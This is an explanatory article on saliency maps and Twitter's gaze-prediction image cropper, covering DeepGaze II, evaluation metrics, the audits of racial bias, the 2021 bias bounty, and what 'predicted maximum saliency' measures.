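# Saliency maps as explanations of vision models, and what predicted maximum saliency measures

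## Two meanings of saliency, and the image cropper in which they meet

In computer vision, "saliency" can mean either how likely people are to look at a given part of an image or how much a model's output depends on that part. Researchers draw both as coloured maps over the image and call both "saliency maps", so readers often cannot tell which kind they are looking at. From 2018, Twitter (now X) used saliency in the first sense, cropping users' photographs around the point where a model predicted people would look. When users saw whose faces the cropper kept and whose it cut, they wanted to know what in the photographs had led to those crops. That is saliency in the second sense, and a prediction of where people will look does not show it.

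Twitter cropped images to give the pictures in its timeline a uniform shape. Until it began testing a change in March 2021, it cropped every image that was not in the 16:9 format, according to Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today* (2021). If a photo was twice as tall as it was wide, a 16:9 preview of its full width could show just over a quarter of its height. To decide which part to show, the cropper laid a grid over the photo and computed a saliency score for each grid point, with higher scores where the model predicted more looking. A heat map displays these scores over the photo, with one colour for high scores and another for low. The cropper then took the single point with the highest score, the focal point, and trimmed the height around it, or the width if the photo was too wide. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021),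 the company's own audit, describes these steps and illustrates them with a picture of two people separated by a white gap. The illustration shows the heat map, a yellow dot on the focal point, and a different crop around that point for each preview shape.

The scores came from a gaze-prediction model, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values, and training adjusts those values, example by example, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A gaze-prediction model is trained on photographs paired with recordings from an eye tracker, a device that registers where a viewer's eyes briefly stop. Each stop is called a fixation. Given a new photograph, the trained network outputs a gaze map, with one saliency score for each location. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), which presents a more recent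 gaze-prediction model, calls this output "predicted fixation density", a name that is harder to misread.

Twitter's descriptions of saliency changed over time. When it announced the cropper, Twitter defined a salient region as one that a person is likely to look at "when freely viewing the image", but in the next paragraph it described centring the crop on "the most interesting region". In October 2020, Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) defined saliency as "where people might look first". In May 2021, its *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) described it as what a person "might want to see first". An eye tracker can record what people look at and in which order, but not what they find interesting or want to see. Yee and colleagues are more careful and treat gaze as a proxy for importance, one that researchers proposed because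 importance itself is relative and hard to quantify. The proxy can fail in ordinary cases. For example, a number on a sports jersey may draw the eye without being the reason anyone posted the photo.

### What "attend to" can mean

People who ask "What does the model attend to?" about a cropper may mean any of three things.

They may really be asking where people would look in the photo. A gaze map predicts this, and the way to check the prediction is to compare it with eye-tracking data from people viewing the photo.

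A saliency map can also show which pixels a model's output depends on. This kind of map, called an attribution map, scores each pixel or region by its contribution to an output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that gives an image a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bus". Many attribution maps start from the gradient. If *f* is the classifier's score for "dog" and *x* is the brightness of one pixel, the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x* is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the pixels. A heat map of the gradient is bright where a small change to the image would change the score a lot. Other methods cover one region at a time and record how far the score falls. Neither approach measures where people look, so an eye tracker cannot show that an attribution map is wrong. Testing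 the map requires changing the pixels and observing how the output changes.

The question can also be about attention weights, which only some networks have. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models and many vision models, cuts an image into small patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. At each layer, it updates each patch's description by mixing in information from the others, in proportions called attention weights that it calculates from the patches themselves. In the standard design, the weights are never negative, and those used to update any one patch add up to 1. A large weight means that much of one patch's information went into the description of another at that step. Many more steps follow before the output, so a patch with a large weight in a middle layer may still have little influence on the result.

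The meaning of "attention" also shifts between these senses in commercial products. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, reports that Apple offers developers two kinds of saliency: "attention-based", from a model trained on eye movements, and "objectness-based", from a model trained to find foreground objects. In Apple's term, "attention" refers to the attention of the people who looked at the pictures. Twitter's cropper had no transformer attention weights because its model was a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image and lacks the transformer's mixing step.

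Other models can involve all three. The gaze-prediction model in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* builds on two large image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and DINOv2 is a transformer. For a single photograph, the model outputs a gaze map and DINOv2 computes attention weights. A researcher could also compute an attribution map for the saliency score at one location. There is no general reason to expect the three maps to be bright in the same places.

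### One photograph, three croppers

The most famous test image in the Twitter dispute shows why the distinction matters in practice. It contains portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the US Senate, separated by a block of white, and no preview has room for both. Twitter's focal point fell on McConnell's face. When Prabhu and colleagues gave the same image to two other companies' systems, Apple's model put its highest score on McConnell's red tie, and Google's cropping service, set to the same crop shape, kept Obama.

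Such a disagreement is unsurprising, because a gaze map is the output of a particular network with a particular training history and does not simply record a property of the photograph. Google's service returns a crop and no map, so only its decision is visible. The disagreement does not show which system came closest to human gaze, because that would take recordings of people looking at the picture.

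The gaze map shows that a point on McConnell's face scored highest, which was already clear from the crop, but it does not show why Twitter's model favoured him. The reason might be his skin tone, the contrast between his face and its surroundings, his glasses, or the white block, and the map would look the same in each case. The pixels responsible may even lie away from the bright spot, since the network can use the whole image in scoring each point. Yee and colleagues found that joining two portraits into one image changed how often the model favoured one racial group over another, so the surroundings do matter. They suspected contrast as a cause of the disparities but called their evidence for it speculative, although they had the model, the code and thousands of gaze maps.

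Explaining the highest score takes a further step. One can compute an attribution map for that score, or change only the background of the photograph and run the model again. A photograph edited for this purpose is called a counterfactual image. In both cases, the gaze map is what needs explaining.

If the highest saliency score on one face is 5.1 and the highest on the other is 5.0, the maximum is 5.1. The argmax is the place where that score occurs, a point on the first face. Twitter's cropper needed only the argmax, so it would have made the same crop if the scores had been 5.1 and 2.0.

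### From the announcement to the contest

Twitter announced gaze-based cropping on 24 January 2018, according to Digital Trends' *Twitter is using A.I. to ditch those awful auto-cropped photos*. The previous system looked for the most prominent face and cropped to the middle of the image when it found none. On Friday 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the cropper favoured his face over that of a Black colleague, and over the weekend other users began running their own tests, as Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* recounts. Twitter's later posts date these complaints to October, but that was when it replied, promising on 1 October to rely less on automatic cropping. In March 2021 it tried uncropped photos with a small group of users, and on 5 May it gave them to everyone on its iPhone and Android apps. Reports give either month as the date of Twitter's retreat from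 automatic cropping. On 19 May it announced the results of its audit, which had found disparities by race and gender. Photos on the website still went through the cropper, and that summer a spokeswoman told Tech Brew that shutting the algorithm down was "a work in progress".

The audit team did not think it had found everything, so Twitter invited outsiders to look for more. Kyra Yee, the audit's lead author, later described it to Tech Brew as good but limited, with race reduced to Black and white. Companies have long paid hackers to report security flaws, and Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, applied the same idea to bias. Twitter (2021) shared the model and the cropping code again and asked entrants to write their own assessments of the model's harms. Entries were open from 30 July to 6 August 2021.

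There were eight entries hours before the deadline and about four times as many by the next morning. Staff had less than two days to grade them before four judges, including Twitter's head of security, Peiter Zatko, decided the prizes. Points varied by type of harm, and the scoring rewarded written argument as well as code, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Harms that affect more people also earned more points. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this steers entrants away from small groups, who can suffer the worst harms. Twitter announced the winners on 8 August at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021), with half going to first place.

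Users in September 2020 could upload a picture and see the crop, which shows roughly where the highest score lay but not how high it was. The entrants, like anyone with the code, could read the score itself and watch it rise or fall as they altered a picture, even when the crop stayed the same.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, won first prize with this kind of experiment. He used an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture, in his case the face of a person who does not exist. He raised the scores of such faces by editing them, and the edits tended to make the faces lighter-skinned, younger and slimmer. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* quotes him as writing that "the predicted maximum saliency increases by a combination of changes"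 of this sort.

"Predicted maximum saliency" refers precisely to one number, the highest score that the model gives to any location in the image. Press accounts soon described it differently. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, for instance, describes a tool that "optimizes faces" so that the cropper is less likely to cut them out. Raising the score may well have that effect in a group photo, where any of several faces could have the top score. But in a portrait of one person, the score can rise while the focal point stays on the same cheek, which leaves the preview unchanged.

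A higher score may mean that people's eyes would be more likely to land on the edited face. If so, the contest revealed something about human viewers, or at least about the viewers whose fixations were in the training data. But the score would also rise if the edits produced a pattern of pixels that this network responds to strongly and people do not.

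## How a gaze-prediction model scores an image

*DeepGaze II* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2016) describes the gaze-prediction model on which Twitter based its own. For each pixel of a photograph, the model outputs the probability that a fixation chosen at random from those of several viewers lies on that pixel. Anyone with an eye tracker and enough viewers can check such a prediction.

### The recordings

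People see sharply only with the fovea, a small central part of the retina, so they move their eyes several times a second to point it at what they want to see. Most training data for gaze-prediction models comes from free viewing, in which a participant looks at a photograph for a few seconds without a search task. Researchers show the same photograph to several people and pool their fixations. MIT1003, a standard dataset that Twitter used, contains the fixations of 15 people on 1,003 images.

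Pooling reduces the gaze data for each photo to a set of points, without recording who looked at each point or when. A spot that five people each looked at once therefore counts as much as a spot that one person looked at five times.

The points also cluster towards the middle of the frame, whatever the photo shows, a tendency called centre bias. According to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), this is partly because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and partly because viewers tend to look there when they see fixed images in a laboratory. The strength of the bias varies with the task and the dataset, so DeepGaze II handles it separately from what the network computes from the picture.

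A typical eye-tracking dataset has a few thousand images at most, with some hundreds of fixations on each, which is very little for training a large neural network. Using a computer mouse instead of an eye tracker made it possible to collect a larger dataset, SALICON, which has 10,000 images. Participants move the pointer to bring parts of a blurred image into focus, and researchers treat the pointer's positions as if they were fixations.

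### From pixels to probabilities

The other way to get around the shortage is to reuse a network already trained on a much larger dataset. *Deep Gaze I* (Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge, 2014) used a network trained to recognise objects. It reasoned that fixations cluster around objects, so such a network should already compute much of what is needed to predict gaze.

DeepGaze II uses a stronger object-recognition network, the convolutional network VGG-19. Each filter in VGG-19 produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and filters in late layers respond to more complex ones, such as parts of a face. DeepGaze II takes 512 feature maps from each of five late stages, so 2,560 numbers describe each location. Training DeepGaze II does not change VGG-19's weights.

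A second, much smaller network, called the readout network, then turns these 2,560 numbers into one. Its four layers produce 16, 32, 2 and finally 1 number for each location, using about 41,500 adjustable weights in total. The readout network performs the same calculation at every location and never combines one location with its neighbours, so the surroundings can affect the result only through VGG-19, whose late filters each cover a large patch of the photo.

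Three steps remain. The model blurs the readout's output slightly, which smooths the prediction. Call the blurred value at a location *s*(*x*, *y*). It then adds the logarithm of the centre bias, *b*(*x*, *y*), which is the share of fixations that fall on that location when one ignores what the images show. Finally, a function called the softmax raises *e* to the power of each sum and divides by the total over the whole image:

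*p*(*x*, *y*) = exp[*s*(*x*, *y*) + log *b*(*x*, *y*)] / Σ exp[*s* + log *b*]

Because exp(log *b*) is *b*, the numerator equals *b*(*x*, *y*) × exp *s*(*x*, *y*), so the centre bias acts as a multiplier. If two locations have the same *s* but *b* is four times as high at one of them, the model predicts four times as many fixations there. The division makes all the probabilities in a photo add up to 1, so raising *s* at only one location lowers the probability everywhere else.

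Training adjusts the readout weights and the width of the blur to make the recorded fixations as probable as possible. The quantity to maximise is the average log-likelihood,

(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ | *I*ᵢ),

where the *i*-th of *N* recorded fixations fell at (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) on image *I*ᵢ. The model cannot improve this figure by predicting high values everywhere, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. It also pays heavily for ruling out a place where someone did look. If the probability at a fixated pixel drops to a thousandth of what it was, that fixation's contribution falls by about 7.

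Kümmerer and colleagues trained the readout network on SALICON's mouse data and then on the real fixations of MIT1003. In the second stage they trained ten versions, each on nine-tenths of the images, and for new photographs they average the ten predictions. One of the model's worst results was on a photograph of a bakery. People looked at the baked goods, as the model predicted, but also at the shop's logo on the window. The model missed the logo, presumably because the lettering was faint and partly hidden.

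### Grading a gaze map

Researchers have several ways to measure how well a gaze map matches recorded fixations, and the measures often disagree.

The most common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It compares pairs of locations in the same image, one where somebody looked and one chosen at random. AUC is the proportion of pairs in which the map gives the fixated location the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so replacing every probability with its logarithm would not change the AUC.

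Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) also depends on how much the scores differ. It rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the values at the fixated pixels. An NSS of 2 means that people looked at places that scored, on average, two standard deviations above the map's mean.

Information gain compares the model with the centre bias alone:

IG = (1/*N*) Σ [log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ | *I*ᵢ) − log₂ *b*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)]

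The gain is in bits per fixation. A gain of 1 bit means that the model typically assigns twice as much probability as the centre bias does to the places where people looked. A gain of 0 means that the model predicts fixations no better than the centre bias. Because people look at different places, no map can predict every fixation, so researchers estimate the achievable gain by predicting each viewer's fixations from those of the other viewers. On 463 images from MIT1003, DeepGaze II reached 87% of that estimate. Its predecessor reached 56%, and eDN, the best model of 2014, reached 34%.

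*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) shows that no single map can do well on all these measures, even if the model knows the true probabilities, because different maps score best on different measures. For information gain, the best map is the true probability density *p*. If a model submits another density *q*, its expected gain falls by Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For NSS, the expected score is Σ *p* × *q*, where *q* is now the rescaled map. Among maps with the same mean and spread, this sum is largest when *q* has the same shape as *p*, so the density is also the best map for NSS.

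Shuffled AUC draws its comparison points from the centre bias *b* instead of from the whole image. Being bright in the middle then doesn't raise a map's score, and the best map is the fixation density *p* divided by *b*. For measures that compare the map with a blurred picture of the fixations, the best map is a blurred version of *p*.

The paper tested this with an invented fixation density, from which it drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations. It made five maps from the density, each designed for one or two of seven measures. Each map scored best on the measures it was designed for, and none scored best on all seven. The paper then compared six real models. With their original maps, the models' ranking depended on the measure. When each measure had its own map, computed from the same predictions without retraining, the ranking was the same on all seven, with DeepGaze II first.

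In the paper's illustrations, changing the type of map alters the picture more than changing the model does. Heat maps may look very different even when they come from the same prediction, or look alike when the models behind them disagree. Readers of the Twitter dispute mostly saw such pictures without being told how the scores were converted to colours, so they had little chance of judging the predictions by eye.

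### Twitter's faster version

DeepGaze II was too slow for Twitter to run on every photo its users uploaded. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018) describes how Twitter's researchers reduced the computation it needed. They first replaced VGG-19 with smaller networks. FastGaze uses VGG-11, a version with fewer layers, and DenseGaze uses DenseNet-121, which has a more efficient design. They then applied two further techniques.

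In knowledge distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. The researchers trained ten DeepGaze II models, averaged their gaze maps for the SALICON images, and used the averages as targets for the small networks. This gave them enough data to adjust the object-recognition features as well as the readout, whereas DeepGaze II's own training had adjusted only the readout. The training objective gave a weight of 0.9 to agreement with DeepGaze II's maps and 0.1 to agreement with the real fixations in MIT1003, so the small networks learned mostly from predictions of where people look rather than from recordings.

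Fisher pruning then removes feature maps that contribute little. Imagine a dial on each feature map that multiplies its values, currently set to 1. Deleting the map means turning the dial to 0. The researchers wanted to know how much the prediction error would rise, without having to delete thousands of maps one at a time and test the result. For each training image *n*, they calculated *g*ₙₖ, the rate at which the error changes as one turns the dial on map *k*. In a fully trained network these rates average out to roughly zero over many images, since otherwise further training would still help. Their squares do not cancel, however, and the estimated rise in error is

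Δₖ = (1/2*N*) Σ *g*ₙₖ²

If turning the dial makes hardly any difference on any image, Δₖ is small and the map can be removed. The researchers also counted the arithmetic operations that each deletion would save. They removed the map with the best trade-off between Δₖ and operations saved, trained a little more, and repeated the procedure. This removed 2,250 of the 2,803 feature maps in one version of FastGaze and cut its running time on a single processor core from 1.39 seconds per image to 0.36.

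The researchers submitted this network and a pruned DenseGaze to the MIT300 benchmark, a set of 300 images whose fixations its organisers keep private. The results were as follows, with the cost in billions of operations for an image of 640 by 480 pixels:

| Model | AUC | NSS | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze II | 88% | 1.29 | 240.6 |
| DenseGaze, pruned | 86% | 2.16 | 12.8 |
| FastGaze, pruned | 85% | 2.00 | 10.7 |
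| Centre bias alone | 78% | 0.92 | – |

The faster networks score two or three points lower than DeepGaze II on AUC and use about 95% less computation. A centre-bias map, which ignores the photo, already scores 78%, so FastGaze loses nearly a third of DeepGaze II's improvement over that baseline.

NSS scores seem to show the opposite, with DeepGaze II far below models that imitate it. This is most likely because of the type of map submitted. The DeepGaze II entry used the logarithm of the density, spread over 256 grey levels so that each level covered the same number of pixels. This barely changes AUC, which depends only on the order of the pixel values, but it flattens the peaks that raise NSS.

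The comparison on CAT2000 is fairer because none of the models were trained on that dataset. DenseGaze matched DeepGaze II's AUC there and ran about ten times as fast. Even the most heavily pruned network scored better than DeepGaze II on log-likelihood and ran more than 75 times as fast. Twitter's announcement of the cropper, *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*, reports a smaller speedup of ten times.

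The network that cropped users' photos was probably a FastGaze model, since the weights file in Twitter's later release is named "fastgaze". But its training data differed from that of the model in the published tests. The audit by Yee and colleagues lists its training datasets as SALICON, MIT1003 and CAT2000, whereas Theis and colleagues had kept CAT2000 out of training in order to test on it. Prabhu and colleagues point to another discrepancy: Twitter's announcement mentions "some third-party saliency data" used to train the smaller network, and the audit's list includes nothing under that description. The phrase could refer to SALICON, which came from outside Twitter and whose images the published method uses for distillation. Twitter has not confirmed this in either document.

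### Are Twitter's scores probabilities?

As published, the small networks end in the same softmax as DeepGaze II, so their scores add up to 1 over the image. It is unclear from the released code whether the deployed version kept this step. In the notebook that Twitter (2021) published for trying out the cropper, the Python code passes a photo and the weights file to a compiled program, which calculates the scores, and then draws the crops that come back. One could check for normalisation by running the program on a few dozen varied photos and adding up each photo's scores over the grid. If the total is the same every time, the scores are normalised.

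The crop would be the same either way, because the softmax changes the values but keeps their order.

Normalisation makes a large difference, though, when comparing scores between photographs. Suppose a portrait has one strong peak, and an editor adds a second face beside the first. Normalised scores always add up to the same total, so the first face's score falls even if the network responds to it as before. Without normalisation, its score need not change. Image size has a similar effect if there is one score per pixel. A photo of 1,024 by 768 pixels has an average probability of about 1.3 millionths per pixel, and one with twice as many pixels has half that average. Whether a rise in the score means more predicted gaze or less competition from the rest of the picture therefore depends on whether the scores are normalised.

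### New photographs and new viewers

*Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* gives reasons to doubt that predicting gaze on still images is close to a solved problem, a possibility some researchers were considering by the early 2020s, when progress on MIT300 had levelled off. The paper uses five eye-tracking datasets, including MIT1003 and CAT2000, to test how well a model trained on some of them predicts the fixations in another.

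The model follows the DeepGaze design, with CLIP and DINOv2 in place of VGG-19. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its information gain was more than 40% lower than after training on all five. When they trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, 58% of that loss remained. The average gain was then 0.77 bits per fixation, compared with 1.03 for the model trained on all five.

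AUC fell only from 0.891 to 0.876, while the information gain dropped by a quarter. A model can rank locations well in an unfamiliar setting and still be badly wrong about how many fixations each will get. A cropper needs only the top of the ranking, so these errors may affect it less than an application that depends on the probabilities themselves.

The researchers suspected that the datasets differ less in what the pictures show than in how people viewed them, so they gave the model fewer than 20 extra settings for each dataset. Ten weight the scales at which the model processes the image, some relative to the picture and others relative to how large it appeared to the viewer. A few describe the shape and strength of the centre bias. One sets the width of the blur, since fixations scatter more widely around an object in some datasets than in others. Another, called priority scaling, controls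 how much more gaze strong candidates get than weak ones, such as a face compared with a house.

Adjusting only these settings to the new dataset closed 76% of the gap that training on four datasets had left, and raised the average gain to 0.97 bits. Recordings for five to ten images were enough to beat the average settings of the other datasets, and 50 images gave nearly the full benefit. Most of the improvement came from adjusting the centre bias and the image scales.

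Close to 60% of the original loss remained after training on more varied data, and the paper's abstract attributes this share to dataset-specific biases. The settings account for about three-quarters of it, or 44% of the original loss. The researchers suggest that the rest may include differences in which kinds of objects people look at, which their settings do not capture. They also leave out differences between groups of viewers, so the paper cannot show whether a model trained on one population's fixations would fit another's.

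The 40% figure does not come from Twitter's network, which was older and smaller. But the researchers found the same pattern in several other object-recognition networks, including the one in DeepGaze II, so Twitter's probably shows it too. People scrolling through a timeline see small pictures between blocks of text, often for less than a second, while people in a laboratory see one photograph filling the screen. The paper's remedy would need at least a few dozen eye-tracking recordings made under timeline conditions, and the published tests of Twitter's network use only benchmark images.

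The newer model still overrates objects in the background and underrates abstract drawings and simple patterns. In one photo, it also fails to predict that people look at a spot where something else blocks the view.

### Is there one thing to predict?

Some critics think the problem starts with the word "saliency". *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"*, which accompanies the audit by Prabhu and colleagues, says researchers have used it to mean visual contrast, perceived quality, importance, interestingness and even intention. It finds a similar mix of meanings in Twitter's paper and places saliency prediction close to "AI snake-oils" such as software said to read emotions from faces.

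Another objection in the critique is that a heat map doesn't show how gaze changes over time. People look at different things in the first half second than they do after five seconds. *How much time do you have?*, a paper on "multi-duration saliency" that the critique cites, models these changes. The critique also raises the question of which viewing time Twitter's training data represents, and why.

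Suppose that everyone who sees a photo of a politician at a lectern looks at the face first and then spends several seconds reading the sign on the lectern. The highest score would fall on the face if the data covered only the first half second of viewing, and on the sign if it covered five seconds. Both results would be correct, but a cropper would crop the photo differently for each.

Kümmerer and colleagues define a saliency model as one that predicts the probability density of fixations on an image, which has nothing to do with importance or interest. Once the viewers, task, display and viewing time are specified, the density is a definite quantity, and researchers can estimate it as closely as they like by recording more people. Software that reads emotions from faces has no comparable record to check against. As an objection about definitions, the comparison with snake oil is therefore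 unfair to the research, though it is fairer to a company that described its predicted fixations as "the most interesting region".

The objection about time is harder to dismiss, because the same definition requires a stated viewing time. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, the best value for the priority scaling differed between datasets and clearly depended on how long viewers had seen each picture, although presentation time did not explain all of the differences. A gaze map is therefore incomplete without its viewing conditions.

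The critique's most vivid example conflates the two objections. During the 2020 US vice-presidential debate, a fly landed on a candidate's head and became the main thing people talked about afterwards. A model's gaze map of the scene was bright on the eyes, nose and mouth and almost dark on the fly. The critique treats the fly as the most salient part of the image but includes no recordings of where people looked. Viewers may well have stared at the fly, in which case the model made an error that eye tracking could reveal. Or they may have glanced at it and gone back to the face, as people usually do when someone is talking, and then remembered the fly because it was unusual. In that case, the map predicted gaze correctly but did not show what made the picture worth sharing.

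Twitter's score is hard to interpret even under the stricter definition, because its model was trained on a mix of mouse movements, another model's predictions, and eye-tracking datasets with different viewing conditions. The score estimates where people's fixations fall over a viewing period that Twitter never stated. It cannot predict "where people might look first", which is how the company described it in October 2020, because pooling fixations discards their order.

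## From a gaze map to one number and one crop

Write *S*(*x*, *i*) for the saliency score that a gaze-prediction model gives to grid point *i* of image *x*, where *x* now stands for the whole image and no longer for a coordinate. The predicted maximum saliency is then

*M*(*x*) = max over *i* of *S*(*x*, *i*)

The focal point is the location of that score:

*i*\*(*x*) = argmax over *i* of *S*(*x*, *i*)

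Neither quantity records whether the map has another peak almost as high, or where that peak lies.

Every image yields a number and a crop, even a photo of a blank wall. According to Apple's *Cropping Images Using Saliency*, a guide for app developers, the map from Apple's gaze-prediction model highlights the middle of an image when nothing in it stands out, which is consistent with centre bias. A focal point therefore doesn't mean the image contains anything worth looking at.

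### How Twitter placed the crop

The grid of scored points could be fairly coarse. Twitter explained in 2018 that it did not need pixel-level predictions because it only wanted to know roughly where the most salient regions were.

Before placing a crop, the cropping function checked whether the left and right halves of the picture nearly mirrored each other. According to Yee and colleagues, it shrank the image to a 10 by 10 grid, compared the saliency scores on the left with those on the right, and took the 95th percentile of the absolute differences. If the result, after some normalisation, fell below a threshold, the function cropped to the centre and ignored the focal point. The Python code that Twitter released, however, applies this test to the colours of the shrunken photo, not its saliency scores. The rule presumably exists because small incidental differences determine which side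 of a symmetrical picture has the highest score.

In all other cases the function centers the crop on the focal point where it can. Prabhu and colleagues tested the Obama–McConnell image, which is 583 pixels wide and 3,000 tall, with a preview whose height was 0.56 times its width. The crop keeps the full width, so it is 0.56 × 583, or about 326, pixels tall. If the focal point were 500 pixels from the top, the preview would run from pixel 337 to pixel 663. If the focal point were at 2,950, a centered crop would end at 3,113, beyond the end of the image, so the function would slide the crop up to end at 3,000. The focal point would then be near the bottom of the preview.

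Some other croppers look for the frame with the highest total saliency. Take a strip of seven cells with these shares of the predicted gaze, and a frame that covers three neighbouring cells:

0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20

The focal point is the cell at the far left, so Twitter's rule would show the three leftmost cells, which hold 40% of the predicted gaze. A cropper that maximises total predicted gaze would choose the three cells on the right, which hold 55%. If the strip were a photo of a speaker and an audience, Twitter's rule would keep the speaker, while maximising the total would keep the audience.

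When the scores are probabilities, the total inside a frame is the predicted share of fixations that land there. Maximising this total therefore more closely matches the aim of keeping what people look at. But it can select a cluttered background over one small face, and it requires evaluating many frames for every preview shape, whereas Twitter's method found one point and reused it.

### Comparing the maximum between images

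Suppose an image has four cells with raw values of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and a softmax turns these values into shares of the predicted gaze. The highest share is

*M* = *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹ + *e*⁰ + *e*⁰) = 7.39 / 12.11 = 0.61

Widening the picture to include a fifth cell, also with a raw value of 2, raises the denominator to 19.50 and lowers *M* to 0.38. The object in the first cell and the network's raw response to it do not change.

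Taking logarithms separates the strongest response from its competition. If *s*ᵢ is the raw value at point *i*, then

log *M* = max *s*ᵢ − log Σ exp *s*ᵢ

Retouching a portrait to remove a bright earring would reduce the sum, and so could raise *M* without changing the face. An image with a stronger maximum response can even have a lower *M*. Raw values of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give an *M* of 0.71, while 3, 3, 1 and 0 give only 0.46. When used to compare images, a normalised *M* therefore measures both how concentrated the gaze map is and how strongly its most salient object draws the eye.

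Apple also warns developers that an object's saliency can vary from one video frame to the next because of subtle changes in composition, such as different framing or a new subject.

The problem affects the evidence that joining two portraits changes the model's racial preferences. Yee and colleagues tested unjoined portraits by scoring each one separately and picking the one with the higher maximum, which reversed the preference among men. Joining probably does matter, but this method also changes the quantity being compared. If the scores were normalised, a portrait could have the higher maximum because its background was plain, or because it was small and its scores were spread over fewer grid points. The experiment cannot separate these effects from a change in how the network responds to the faces.

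Unnormalised scores are not lowered by high scores elsewhere in the picture, but training with a softmax does not fix their overall level. Raw values of 7, 6, 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1, 0 and 0, because adding a constant to every value multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not penalise the network for producing values around 7 in one photo and around 2 in another. Raw maxima may still be comparable in practice, for example between slightly edited versions of one portrait, but this needs to be checked for each network.

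Comparisons within a single image are safer. In the four-cell example, the first cell gets *e* (about 2.7) times as much predicted gaze as the cell beside it, and adding the fifth cell doesn't change that ratio as long as the raw values stay the same. A convolutional network, however, may change those values when the surroundings change.

### Grid size, blur and rescaling

Grid size affects a normalised *M* in the same way as photo size. If a finer grid splits every cell into four, the score of a broad, smooth peak falls to about a quarter. Dividing each score by the area of its cell removes most of this effect. With unnormalised scores, a coarse grid may instead underestimate the height of a narrow peak because no grid point falls on top of it.

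Blurring replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and an average cannot exceed the largest value that went into it. *M* therefore falls or stays the same, and narrow peaks lose the most. The focal point may move as well. Take a row of scores:

0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 0

Suppose a row of scores has a 9 between two 0s and, elsewhere, three 6s together. The focal point is the 9. If a blur replaces each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the 9 drops to 3, while the middle 6 stays at 6 and becomes the new focal point. In the same way, a blur could move the focal point from a small bright badge to a large face. When the blur comes before the softmax, as in DeepGaze II, it can even raise the normalised *M*, because it may leave the top of a broad peak unchanged while lowering other peaks.

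Enlarging a finished map has less effect. Apple's model returns a 68 by 68 grid of scores whatever the shape of the photo, so on the Obama–McConnell image each cell covers an area about 9 pixels wide and 44 tall. To find a focal point, Prabhu and colleagues first stretched this map to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which fills in new values by averaging neighbouring cells. The new values cannot exceed the old maximum, but they make the focal point look more precise than it is, since the map cannot distinguish McConnell's collar from the knot of his tie if both lie in one cell.

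Shrinking the photo before the model scores it could change the output, because the network then receives different pixels. Yee and colleagues scaled all their portraits to a height of 256 pixels and repeated the joined-image test with 5,000 pairs. Each group won about as often as before. This suggests that the winner does not depend much on the photos' original size, but it does not show that the value of *M* is equally stable.

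### Argmax bias

Suppose a photo shows two people and the preview has room for one. The model gives 51% of the predicted gaze to Ana's face and 49% to Ben's, and the two peaks have the same shape, so the highest point is on Ana. Twitter's rule shows Ana every time. A cropper that chose its focal point at random, in proportion to the scores, would show her 51% of the time. Yee and colleagues call the amplification of such a small difference "argmax bias".

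The paper argues that picking the most probable answer minimises errors when the photos resemble the training data and each prediction is independent, but that predictions on a social network are not independent. Everyone who uploads the photo gets the same crop, and nobody who sees the preview learns that the alternative was almost as likely. Shares also follow a power law, so a few posts reach enormous audiences while most reach hardly anyone. If the photo of Ana and Ben is one of those few, many people will associate the event with Ana, who may then be more widely recognised and shared again. The paper illustrates this with a group picture of AI researchers whose upper and lower halves score almost equally. Moving from the highest-scoring point to the second highest shifts the crop from the bottom of the picture to the top.

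Yee and colleagues left measuring the effect to later work, and said user studies could test whether viewers draw such conclusions. Some of the argument can be checked with arithmetic, though.

Twitter's rule gives Ana every preview whether ten people see the photo or ten million do. Sharing therefore increases the number of people who see only her, but does not in itself make the split more unequal. The power law matters because when a handful of photos account for most of the views, a person or group that loses in those photos has little chance of making up for it in others.

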